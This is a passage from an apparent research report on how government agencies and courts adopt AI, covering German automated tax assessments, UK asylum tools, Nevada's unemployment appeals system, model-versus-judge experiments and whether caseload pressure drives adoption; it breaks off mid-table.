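Government agencies have several reasons to automate decisions sooner than courts do. One is that an agency like the IRS handles far more cases than any single court, and software costs roughly as much to build for a thousand cases as for a million. Another is that agencies tend to apply narrower rules. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, list three features that make government tasks suitable for automation: clear documentation, consistent structure and repetition. They also cite research showing that officials spend only a small part of their time on decisions that call for discretion, so AI could save an agency a lot of work even if officials still made all the decisions.

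Agencies are also hierarchies, so the head of an agency can tell every caseworker to use a tool, whereas judicial independence limits what anyone can tell a judge to do. People affected by an agency's decision can usually appeal it, eventually to a judge. This makes automated mistakes easier to tolerate, though the right to appeal helps only the people who use it.

Strict legal standards for procedure and record-keeping slow agencies down, because agencies can't simply look up whether an AI system meets them. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, and found none that met all their criteria, which included realistic public-sector tasks and figures for cost and fairness. An agency therefore has to test a tool on its own cases, and in Nevada that took much longer than officials had expected.

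### Tax assessments that no official sees

German income tax shows how far an agency can automate decisions with little or no AI. The tax office calculates what each person owes and sends an assessment, which is binding unless the taxpayer objects. A risk management system screens the returns first. If it finds nothing to check, software completes the assessment and no official reviews the decision. A 2016 law was meant to expand this practice because tax offices were running short of staff.

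The national figures below come from *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government's reply to questions in parliament. The Berlin figures come from a similar reply by the city's finance department, *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, 2025).

| Year | Berlin, income tax cases completed automatically | All of Germany |
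|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.4% | – |
| 2017 | 7.5% | – |
| 2018 | 11.0% | – |
| 2019 | 12.4% | – |
| 2020 | 14.8% | – |
| 2021 | 17.3% | – |
| 2022 | 20.2% | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 2024 | 25.3% | 16.7% |

In 2024 Germans filed 81.1% of their income tax returns electronically. Even if every automated assessment began with an electronic return, officials still handled about four in five electronic returns. Berlin's share grew unevenly over eight years, by an average of about 2.6 percentage points a year, without the clear acceleration expected in the middle of an S-curve.

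Berlin's rate is about 50% higher than the national rate. The federal government cannot publish other states' figures without their consent, so it is hard to say how unusual Berlin is. Within the city, the Marzahn-Hellersdorf office completed 32.9% of its cases automatically in 2024, while the Zehlendorf office completed 19.8%. Berlin's tax offices receive new software at about the same time and apply the same law, so the gap probably comes from differences between their taxpayers. An employee with one salary and few deductions is easier to assess than a landlord with several flats. Even in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, officials handled about two-thirds of the cases.

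Berlin's finance department says new legislation is one factor slowing automation. It lists more than twenty tax laws passed since 2016, most of which gave officials extra checking to do, at least for a while. One of them, aimed at unpaid VAT in online trade, required tax offices to issue paper certificates to sellers until July 2021, when a later change made these unnecessary. New laws also take up the time of programmers who would otherwise extend the automation. This is the department's own explanation, and it hasn't measured how much any single law slowed automation.

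Staff shortages also slow adoption. In September 2025, Berlin had yet to install nine software modules that were ready for use, including one that analyses the automation rate, because it lacked staff and had more urgent work.

Bavaria's auditors question how well the screening works. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier audit, describes a risk management system that still had faults more than ten years after its introduction. The auditors found serious defects in the model that sorts taxpayers into risk classes, and wanted the state to reconsider whether to keep it and to improve the data behind the system. A higher automation rate is not always progress, since an office could raise it by screening less carefully.

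Agencies have automated simple benefit decisions in a similar way, including American rulings on whether a claimant is available for work. Such software follows hand-written rules, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out in their typology of government systems that thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to understand. They also point out that a rule that looks neutral can have unequal effects. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment could disadvantage women who had taken maternity leave.

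### AI that picks out the easy returns

North Rhine-Westphalia, a state in western Germany, is adding an AI module to its processing of tax returns. According to *North Rhine-Westphalia*, a summary by the consultancy PwC, the module works alongside the existing risk management system. It searches the data from a tax return for patterns that mark the case as simple and unlikely to need checking. Software then processes those cases automatically, and officials handle the rest.

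North Rhine-Westphalia began piloting its AI module in May 2025 in four tax offices, with ordinary employees' returns. Four more offices joined in October, according to *KI in der Steuerveranlagung*, a notice from the German professional publisher IWW. The state's finance ministry planned to use the module statewide from spring 2026, when offices would start on returns for 2025. North Rhine-Westphalia is also developing it for the other states, through the joint programme that supplies their tax software, so a successful pilot could lead to its use across the country.

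This module is hard to place on the five levels. Nobody reviews the assessments it lets through, so they are unreviewed decisions, but the AI only determines whether a human looks at the return, and other software calculates the tax. Counting these cases towards the milestone for agency decisions would therefore be misleading, because that milestone requires AI to propose or issue the outcome.

The state would also bear most of the cost of the module's mistakes. If the module wrongly lets a return through, the office accepts the taxpayer's own figures, so she loses money only if she made an error that raises her own tax. Wisconsin's model for unemployment claims was similar in that it could release payments but not refuse them. These are only two examples, but they suggest that agencies find it easier to drop the human check when the automatic decision is to approve.

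### Asylum claims in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that both run on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The briefing is by a campaigner at the Open Rights Group and a co-author at SOAS University of London.

Asylum Case Summarisation produces a short summary of an applicant's interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that answers a caseworker's questions about conditions in a country by finding and summarising the relevant passages in the ministry's country notes. Both tools are at the research and summary level. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that a caseworker who uses the search tool still needs to open the full country note. On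 the summaries, the minister Alex Norris told parliament that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*).

The Home Office tested an AI summary tool in two eight-week phases in 2024, with 60 decision-makers in May and June and 45 in September and October. Another 50 tested a policy search tool between October and December. The evaluation found that both tools saved time, but described the pilots as small and recommended addressing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout.

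Technical specialists in the pilot also read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the faulty ones, a safeguard that would be expensive to keep. Alsherif and Deen report that in ordinary use caseworkers don't have to verify the AI's output against the original material. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because someone can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. But it leaves unclear where the time saving comes from. Some of it could be genuine, since caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher on a case. If the summary also leads people to skim the transcript, the official safeguard is weaker than it sounds.

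The policy search reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. The minister told parliament in December 2025 that the summary tool was still in development, with a full rollout planned for the new year (Norris (2025), in *Asylum*). It went live on 27 April 2026. In another answer, also dated 28 April, the minister described it as "not yet fully operational" (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*), perhaps because officials had drafted that answer before the launch. GPT-4o was almost two years old by then, so an agency that takes this long to introduce a tool may be using a model well behind the best available.

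These dates show when caseworkers got access. The Home Office hasn't said what share of asylum decisions involve either tool, so it isn't clear that use is routine. Outsiders can't easily find out, because applicants aren't told about the tools and neither appears in the government's public register of algorithms. Applicants therefore can't correct a mistaken summary of their interview, and a forecaster who measured adoption from the register would have missed both tools.

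Alsherif and Deen want the government to suspend the tools, and the Open Rights Group has published a legal opinion that the tools are probably unlawful. Meanwhile, the Home Office is developing an assistant to help caseworkers write the letters telling applicants the outcome, which would extend its use of AI from research and summary to drafting.

### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency had a tool built that proposes who should win an unemployment appeal. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported the plan in June 2024, when the agency had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic. Officials hoped to start using the tool that summer. The agency's chief information officer explained in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025)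 that hiring was difficult because the work needs specialists who know both state and federal law, and the supply of them was limited.

Without AI, an official called a referee hears evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. With the new tool, the hearing stays the same, but a system run by Google then reads the transcript and documents, checks Nevada's laws and regulations, and produces a ruling. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the output as a recommendation to approve, deny or modify the claim, along with the system's analysis. The referee must then review it and sign it off.

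This is a reviewed decision, but the referee has an advantage over an official who sees only a file, because she has already heard the witnesses. She may have made up her mind before she sees the AI's ruling, in which case the tool is closer to a drafting assistant.

Nevada approved the contract for its AI unemployment appeals tool in August 2024. The contract required the tool to reach decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten, and the agency wanted to do slightly better. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, from March 2026, reports that in tests on old appeals the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and didn't draw on all the documents in a case. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer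 than we thought". The agency still expected at that point to start live use in the coming weeks.

By then the backlog that had justified the tool had subsided. The remaining argument for it is speed. The tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a referee needs anywhere from ten minutes to several hours, but human review can add another 10 to 30 minutes. An appeal with AI would then take about 15 to 35 minutes, which saves a lot of time in complicated cases but none in the simplest ones, unless referees review those very quickly. Skip Daly, a state senator who opposes the project, expects people to grow comfortable with relying on the tool.

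Case numbers also matter because they affect the cost per case. The project's total cost is $2.6 million, of which the agency had spent about $1.1 million. If the tool had cleared only the 10,000 appeals outstanding in 2024, it would have cost about $260 per appeal. A tax agency could spread the same sum over millions of returns.

Other accounts make the tool look much further along. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a 2025 award, describes a successful implementation that had cut decision times by up to 75%. It also credits the Department of Justice with confirming the improvement. This is odd because the Department of Labor oversees unemployment insurance. A forecaster who relied on the entry would have dated live use at least half a year too early.

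According to StateScoop, the state's chief information officer said that AI had been prescreening unemployment claims for months and had made approval thirty times faster. He may have meant a different tool from the one for appeals, since a claim comes before an appeal. If he did mean the appeals tool, his account is hard to reconcile with the fact that the agency was still testing it on old cases in March 2026.

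The same agency has already dropped a plan to use AI for invoicing, after concluding that the project wasn't delivering the "promised benefits and expectation". No court had intervened and there was no scandal. The decision became public in a single sentence of an article about the appeals tool, so other agencies may well have abandoned projects that nobody has reported.

### How long agencies took

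| Tool | Starting point | General use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office, policy search | pilot, October 2024 | all asylum decision-makers, July 2025 | 9 months |
| Home Office, interview summaries | pilot, May 2024 | operational, April 2026 | 23 months |
| Nevada, appeals rulings | announcement, June 2024 | not yet in live use, March 2026 | more than 21 months |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, tax module | pilot, May 2025 | planned for spring 2026 | about a year, if the plan held |

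These times are short compared with electronic filing, which took Maryland's courts 28 years. But they make adoption look faster than it usually is. The Home Office must have started work on its tools before the pilots began, and a tool can be available to every caseworker before its use is routine. All four projects were also far enough along for someone to write about them, and all are in rich countries with digital case files.

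The differences among them probably reflect how much harm an unnoticed error could do. A caseworker can check the policy search against a published note in a few minutes. Checking a summary means going back through the transcript, and the pilot version gave no references to it. Checking a ruling means redoing the legal reasoning. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) argues that public bodies struggle with AI for organisational reasons as much as technical ones. That fits Berlin's uninstalled software better than Nevada, where the agency had money, a contract and a director who wanted the tool, but had to wait because the rulings weren't accurate enough.

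Agencies are not clearly ahead of courts in using AI for reading and writing. A chain of command helped the Home Office, which could give a tool to all its asylum decision-makers at once, but judges in England and Wales all have a secure AI assistant too. In Brazil, the courts are ahead of other public bodies. Nevada's tool and the Los Angeles court's tool were both still being tested on old cases when last reported.

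Agencies are more clearly ahead of courts in issuing decisions that no human reviews. German tax offices issue about one in six income tax assessments this way, while no court is reliably known to decide contested cases without human review. But tax assessments are much like the German courts' automated payment orders, since both rely on figures supplied by one side and allow objections afterwards. The type of case may therefore matter more than whether a court or an agency decides it. An agency that hears two conflicting witnesses, as Nevada's referees do, faces much the same difficulties as a court.

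## Experiments on accuracy, speed and human reliance

Nevada's appeals tool was delayed because its rulings weren't accurate enough, but experiments suggest that the best models can now match or beat judges on legal questions when the facts are already settled. The models are less reliable at working out what to ask or what is missing from a file, and trials in real offices have found smaller benefits than the test scores suggest.

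### Language models against federal judges

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave a language model a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. A senior officer had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the judges had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding its crimes even if he hadn't specifically directed his help towards them. The original researchers had written four versions of the file, varying whether precedent supported upholding or overturning the conviction and whether the officer was remorseful or openly scornful of the tribunal. Legally, only the precedent should have mattered.

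The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, decided each version 25 times. It tended to follow the earlier ruling, and the officer's character made no significant difference. The judges did nearly the reverse. When the earlier ruling supported conviction and the officer was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges only 40% of the time. Three judges also gave reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

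Only about eight judges saw each version, and they had an hour to decide. The trial judgments averaged 164,000 words, which made the whole file too long for GPT-4o to process, so it used summaries it had generated. Posner and Saran first posted the results in January 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute. A woman suffers serious injuries in a friend's car, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, while Kansas law caps the award at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. In some versions the case is in Wyoming, where courts use the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it is in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the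 case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both people lived.

Sixty-one federal judges decided this case in 2017 and 2018, and each had 50 minutes. GPT-5 later decided it 200 times, and researchers repeated the test with other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
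| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

In every case, GPT-4.1 chose the state where both people lived, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. A South Dakota court that tested it only on local cases would have found no errors.

The 52% figure probably understates the judges' accuracy. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer, since it lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. Wyoming's rule doesn't allow such weighing, and the judges followed it about 77% of the time on average across the four Wyoming versions. In those versions GPT-5's lead was about 23 percentage points, compared with 48 overall. The judges also applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%, perhaps because some of them thought it unjust to a badly injured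 woman. Legal scholars have argued for a century about whether departing from the law for such a reason is a mistake.

The 200 runs also came from one model answering repeatedly, so they are weak evidence of how other models would decide. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 answers on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline version, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Newer versions have replaced both models, and advising a party is different from judging a case. Still, a court system that bought a single model could apply that model's leanings to every case, whereas human judges' leanings vary.

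### Newer models on eligibility and child welfare

Simple eligibility rules are no longer difficult for leading models. *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026) compared eight language models with a dedicated rules program. Every leading model tested scored 100% on the rules for two British citizenship requirements, knowledge of English and knowledge of life in the UK. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 48.8% on the English-language rules, which matters because an agency with millions of cases and a tight budget might choose such a model. These two sets of rules are among the easier tests in the paper, which mainly studies how models fail when rules contain chains of exceptions.

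A test from November 2026 is more worrying, and nearly all the models it tested were current. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked them to set up a risk prediction for child welfare, where the difficulty is choosing what to predict. Predicting which families an agency will investigate, for example, is different from predicting which children are in danger. Each model made 30 attempts under each condition.

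| Model | Mentioned the issue, no hint | Built the right prediction, no hint | Built the right prediction, given context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 | 3 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 0 | 30 |

When given some context, every model got it right every time. Without that context, GPT-6 Astra built the wrong prediction in all 30 attempts, even though it mentioned the issue in 28 of them. An official who knows the field could supply the missing context in a sentence, but only if she realises that the model needs it. The test covers building a tool rather than deciding a family's case, and all 30 attempts were at the same task, so they provide less evidence than 30 different tasks would.

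Missing facts cause a related problem, which *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) calls "factual presumptuousness". A human adjudicator reading Ms Hall's file might ring the warehouse to find out whether it really offered her day shifts, whereas an AI system may decide without checking. Posner and Saran's experiments could not reveal this fault because the facts in their files were already agreed or found.

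### Legal research tools

The best-known error rates for legal AI are now history. In a 2024 evaluation that Ho co-authored, leading AI research products for lawyers gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. No single new figure replaces that range, because later tests measured different things. Ho and Martin describe several of them:

- The top model now scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks.
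- In a blinded study, contract law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in about 75% of comparisons. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's.
- When asked to find every federal crime in the US Code, a Westlaw AI tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research, and it invented 121.
- In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 compared ten states' laws on open meetings more completely and accurately than Westlaw's tool in at least seven states. For Pennsylvania, the Westlaw tool had analysed a law on municipal pensions.

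Ho and Martin want courts to have access to general-purpose models, and Ho's laboratory at Stanford builds a legal research system, so they aren't neutral between these products. In 2010 Supreme Court Justice Breyer published a 43-page list of federal officials whom the president could remove only for cause. The Stanford system recovered 93% of the list in under an hour and found at least eight more offices that plausibly belonged on it. Federal judges use the AI in legal databases more than general chatbots, so if these comparisons are right, many judges are using some of the weaker tools.

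Errors by the stronger models can be harder to notice. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5, since replaced by a newer version, whether a federal agency had properly answered the public's objections to a rule change that drew 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes, the model downloaded more than 500,000 words of the comments and wrote a useful memo with accurate page references. But it had looked at only the top ten results of each search, and a judge reading the memo would have had no reason to suspect this.

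### Time saved in government offices

In one of the largest trials of AI for office work, the British government gave 20,000 staff licences for Microsoft's assistant, which works inside programs such as Word and Outlook (UK Government, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*). *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports that between September and December 2024, staff estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. The estimate covers office work in general rather than case decisions.

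The Department for Business and Trade, one of the departments taking part, reached a less favourable conclusion in its *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025), which evaluated 1,000 licences from October to December 2024. Staff saved the most time on writing tasks, while scheduling and making images took longer than before, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that staff made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

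That doesn't prove there was no gain. About 70% of the Department for Business and Trade's users were volunteers, only about 300 agreed to let the department analyse their data, and there was no comparison group. The two evaluations could also both be right, because someone who saves ten minutes on one email may spend them improving the next. Both tested 2024 versions of the software, and the models behind it have changed since.

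The Home Office's 2024 trials of its asylum tools involved work closer to adjudication and also found time savings. Specialists removed faulty interview summaries, and the time saved by the summaries would probably be smaller without that check.

Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reports much larger gains at two internal control offices in Brazil's Federal District. Staff took a 20-hour course and used free versions of commercial chatbots. At the health department's office, average processing time fell by 18.2% in 2024, from 17.9 days to about 14.7. At the economic development department's office, it halved in 2025. Gomes designed the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the report that supplied the health department's figures.

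These results cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI, because they include no similar office that did not adopt it. The health office gained a new advisory section in October 2023, just before the improvement began. The office had also been through an unusually hard year, in which a batch of cases nearly ran out of time and staff worked on their days off to finish them. Processing times might well have fallen in 2024 anyway. A change in the mix of cases or a more energetic manager would produce the same pattern.

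### What judges do with the advice

Experiments on how algorithms influence judges began with risk scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score. Imai and his co-authors first analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

It is hard to tell whether a bail decision was correct, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Randomising whether the judge sees a risk score helps, because cases with and without the score are otherwise alike on average, so differences in decisions and later outcomes can be attributed to the score. Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, treated cash bail, a deposit that a defendant must pay to go free, as correct for people who would otherwise have misbehaved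 and incorrect for everyone else. Seeing the score's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a language model would have made them less accurate. The study covered one county, and its language model is far behind current ones. The measure also ignores other things a judge may care about, such as whether a defendant would lose his job in jail.

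*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A newer randomised trial in Utah recorded all the information available to judges, so researchers can model their decisions more fully. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this trial to redesign the same assessment. A well-written draft with reasons may influence a busy judge more than a bare score, which is easy to ignore.

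The first large randomised trial of generative AI with judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built a chatbot that shares the name JudgeGPT with Ferrari and colleagues' paper. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family, now long out of date, and searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes before answering. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups:

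- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six evening classes on how to use it.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 received only the general course.

Training greatly increased judges' use of AI. Judges who took the JudgeGPT classes sent about 212 more prompts each than judges without access, while those who had access but took the general course sent only 25 more. This is much stronger evidence than Gomes's that a lack of training holds back use.

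Pakistan's courts publish case counts by district rather than by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the JudgeGPT classes in spring 2024. At the median share, about 20%, a district resolved roughly 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. An automated comparison of judgments from before and after the training found no decline in quality, and two Pakistani lawyers checked part of that comparison.

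The 6.3% increase in resolved cases is surprisingly large. Judges in the study decided an average of 115 cases a month, so about 21 judges would handle the average district's 29,200 cases a year. About a fifth of them, or four judges, used the tool once or twice a week. To account for the 1,848 extra cases, each of the four would have to resolve about 440 more a year, an increase of nearly a third. Part of the gain probably has another cause, even though the districts looked similar beforehand.

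According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, the researchers redrew the trial's random assignment in April 2024 after interest surged, then held a separate draw in October for 580 more judges. All the judges were volunteers, and it is too early to know how often higher courts will overturn their decisions.

JudgeGPT's chat logs give more direct evidence of how judges used it than questionnaires could. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided what the text should say and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, judges handed over part of the judging, asking the chatbot to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. The researchers had designed JudgeGPT as an assistant, and judges were told in training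 to verify its answers, but some of this use amounts to reviewed decision. Judges in other courts that provide a drafting tool will probably use it this way too.

Neither the Dane County trial nor the Pakistani trial included deliberate errors in the advice to test how many the judges would catch. We therefore still know little about how much protection a human check gives, although most official plans for AI in courts depend on such checks.

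These trials studied judges and officials, not the people whose cases they decided. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate a machine judge they couldn't influence through appointments. They are predicting this, not reporting an experimental result, and people might accept AI for a parking fine but not for a prison sentence. Pakistan's steady appeal rate is only weak evidence that litigants accept AI, because they can object to it only if they know about it.

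### Whether ability still limits adoption

AI's ability is no longer the main limit on its use for clerical work, research and summary, and drafting. Current models make mistakes in all three, but they are useful to someone who checks the result, and a judge loses little by discarding a bad draft.

The experiments support reviewed decisions only where the facts are settled and the file contains the relevant law, as in the choice between Kansas and Nebraska. They offer much less support for a case like Ms Hall's, with two conflicting accounts and a call that someone still needs to make. For unreviewed decisions, the perfect scores on agency rules came from rules so simple that hand-written software could apply them too. Rystrøm and colleagues also report that researchers who studied failed benefits systems in Michigan and the Netherlands often blame too much focus on the decision itself and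 too little on the steps before and after it. Tests that start with a complete file leave out most of those steps.

Good test results have not been enough to make courts adopt AI, partly because the results are hard to apply to a particular court and product. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) explains that legal tests are expensive, that the data are often confidential, and that the developers, law firms and academics who run the tests each have their own incentives and limits. Ho and Martin report that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two of the largest suppliers, opted out of some efforts to compare products. Published studies also go out of date quickly. By the time *Judge AI* appeared in a journal, a court could learn little from it about the models then on sale.

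Courts may also want something that an accuracy score doesn't measure. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner argued that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. He also noted that law students apply rules as rigidly as AI does and asked whether anyone would want them as judges, so even a perfect accuracy score would not persuade someone who agrees with him.

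Individual judges, however, have started using AI without waiting for proof. Before the Pakistani trial, about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with at least one large language model. In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges without access to JudgeGPT said they used generative AI frequently.

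## Caseload statistics and whether pressure speeds adoption

Many people in and around the courts expect backlogs to force the adoption of AI. Courts can't turn cases away, and new judges are expensive and slow to appoint, so when filings rise, either each judge decides more cases or people wait longer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) apply this reasoning to the US federal courts, where only Congress can create judgeships and has created few since 1990. They think something will have to change, and one option they raise is a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

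Overloaded courts also make mistakes that AI could help to catch. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and another 10% contained inconsistencies that called for a smaller award. On the checks that required the most document searching, an AI assistant reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%.

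If pressure drives adoption, the most overloaded systems should be the furthest ahead.

### Brazil

Brazil fits the argument best. CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025) compares its courts in 2024 with European ones.

| | Brazil | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100 residents | 18.55 | 4.44 |
| Judges per 100,000 residents | 9 | 18 |
| New cases per judge | 2,103 | 249 |
| Pending cases per judge | 4,300 | 145 |

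Per person, Brazil has about four times as many new cases as Europe and half as many judges. New cases in Brazil reached 40.9 million in 2025, the most since the series began in 2009 (Souza and Cockell 2026, in *Correio Jurídico*). That total seems to count some disputes more than once, as appeals or as the enforcement of earlier judgments. A narrower count gives 24.7 million. If European countries leave more of these follow-on cases out of their counts, the table exaggerates the gap.

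Pending cases fell by 3.4 million in 2025, to 75.5 million. Tax collection cases alone fell by 4.4 million, so all other pending cases together rose by about a million. The overall drop is therefore not good evidence that AI is reducing the backlog. One regional court closed around 500,000 cases after a Supreme Court ruling on a workers' savings fund, and no AI tool is known to have cleared a backlog on that scale.

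Brazil's courts have a heavy caseload, and about two-thirds of those that answered CNJ's 2025 survey had AI in operation. But the caseload was already heavy years before generative AI arrived, and the courts also had electronic files and a central council promoting AI. Those two advantages, rather than caseload pressure, could be the main reason for the high adoption.

### Systems that fit the argument less well

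The table below compares caseload pressure and AI adoption elsewhere. The backlogs for the Crown Court, the immigration courts and India are rounded official counts from 2025.

| System | Sign of pressure | AI adoption |
|---|---|---|
| US state courts | about two-thirds short of staff, 2025 | 17% of respondents' courts had generative AI |
| Crown Court, England and Wales | more than 75,000 open cases | specialised assistants announced, not yet built in June 2026 |
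| Courts in India | around 50 million pending cases | two national tools in pilots, July 2026 |
| US immigration courts | more than 3 million pending cases | unclear |
| Nevada unemployment appeals | more than 10,000 outstanding, June 2024 | tool still in testing, March 2026 |

A backlog's size depends on the country's size as well as on the pressure, so these rows can't be ranked by pressure. They do show that a country can have a long backlog and little AI for years. In England and Wales, all judges, including those outside the Crown Court, can use the one AI assistant available to the judiciary so far.

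The idea that pressure speeds adoption fits US state courts worst. Warren reports that only about half of the people surveyed in those courts said they had enough time to do their jobs. More than 80% of those in county and municipal courts said their court did not allow AI for court business.

The survey totals don't show whether the short-staffed courts were the ones adopting AI. If every court with generative AI was short-staffed, about a quarter of the short-staffed courts had it and none of the others did, which would fit the argument that pressure speeds adoption well. If the adopters were all fully staffed, the results would suggest the opposite. Either way, at least three-quarters of the short-staffed courts had no generative AI.

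Nevada started the project because of caseload pressure, but the pressure didn't shorten testing, and the backlog subsided before the project was finished. Temporary backlogs may often end before an agency can finish building a system to handle them.

### What could hide the effect

No published study seems to have tested the link between workload and AI use statistically by measuring both in the same courts over several years. The survey of US federal judges is far too small for this, since its 112 respondents amount to about one per district. Even good data could mislead, because a court that adopts AI because of its backlog may then reduce that backlog. A researcher who studied the court later would find heavy AI use and no backlog.

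The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan is an indirect test of whether caseload pressure speeds adoption. Random assignment should have given the groups similar caseloads, yet judges who got the tool without classes on it made little use of it, so being busy wasn't enough to make them adopt it.

Overload can also slow adoption, because somebody has to choose the tool, test it and train people. Warren suggests that some courts lack the capacity to introduce generative AI, and 30% of the respondents expected their technology budgets to fall. In Berlin's tax offices, the staff shortage that was a reason to automate also left finished modules of ordinary software uninstalled. The problem is worse in the United States because each court has to do much of this work itself. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* notes that the country's 14,000 local court jurisdictions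 have no standard technology, which may deter companies that could otherwise sell one product to many courts.

Governments can also respond to a backlog without AI, by paying for more judges or changing the law so that fewer cases need a judge. Shah and Levy mention sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the federal district judges. Such measures relieve the pressure that was expected to lead courts to adopt AI.

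Individual judges can react to caseload pressure much faster than their courts. Yvonne Campos, a judge in San Diego whose docket can reach 130 cases in a day, told a conference in April 2026 that crushing caseloads were driving her colleagues to use AI. Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026) reports that some of them check the arithmetic in child support orders with Claude. Others do quick legal research with Gemini or ChatGPT, because they can't spare the ten minutes that CoCounsel, a specialised legal tool, takes to answer.

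This evidence is thin because only 10% to 12% of the 135 judges Campos surveyed replied, or about 15 people. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that several who tried AI gave up after it produced inaccurate information. Still, the evidence suggests that a rising caseload would probably raise judges' weekly use of AI first, and change what their courts install only much later.

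### More cases from people without lawyers

AI may itself be adding to the caseload. Someone who could not have written a federal complaint can now get a passable one from a chatbot. Shah and Levy counted federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of federal civil cases |
|---|---|---|
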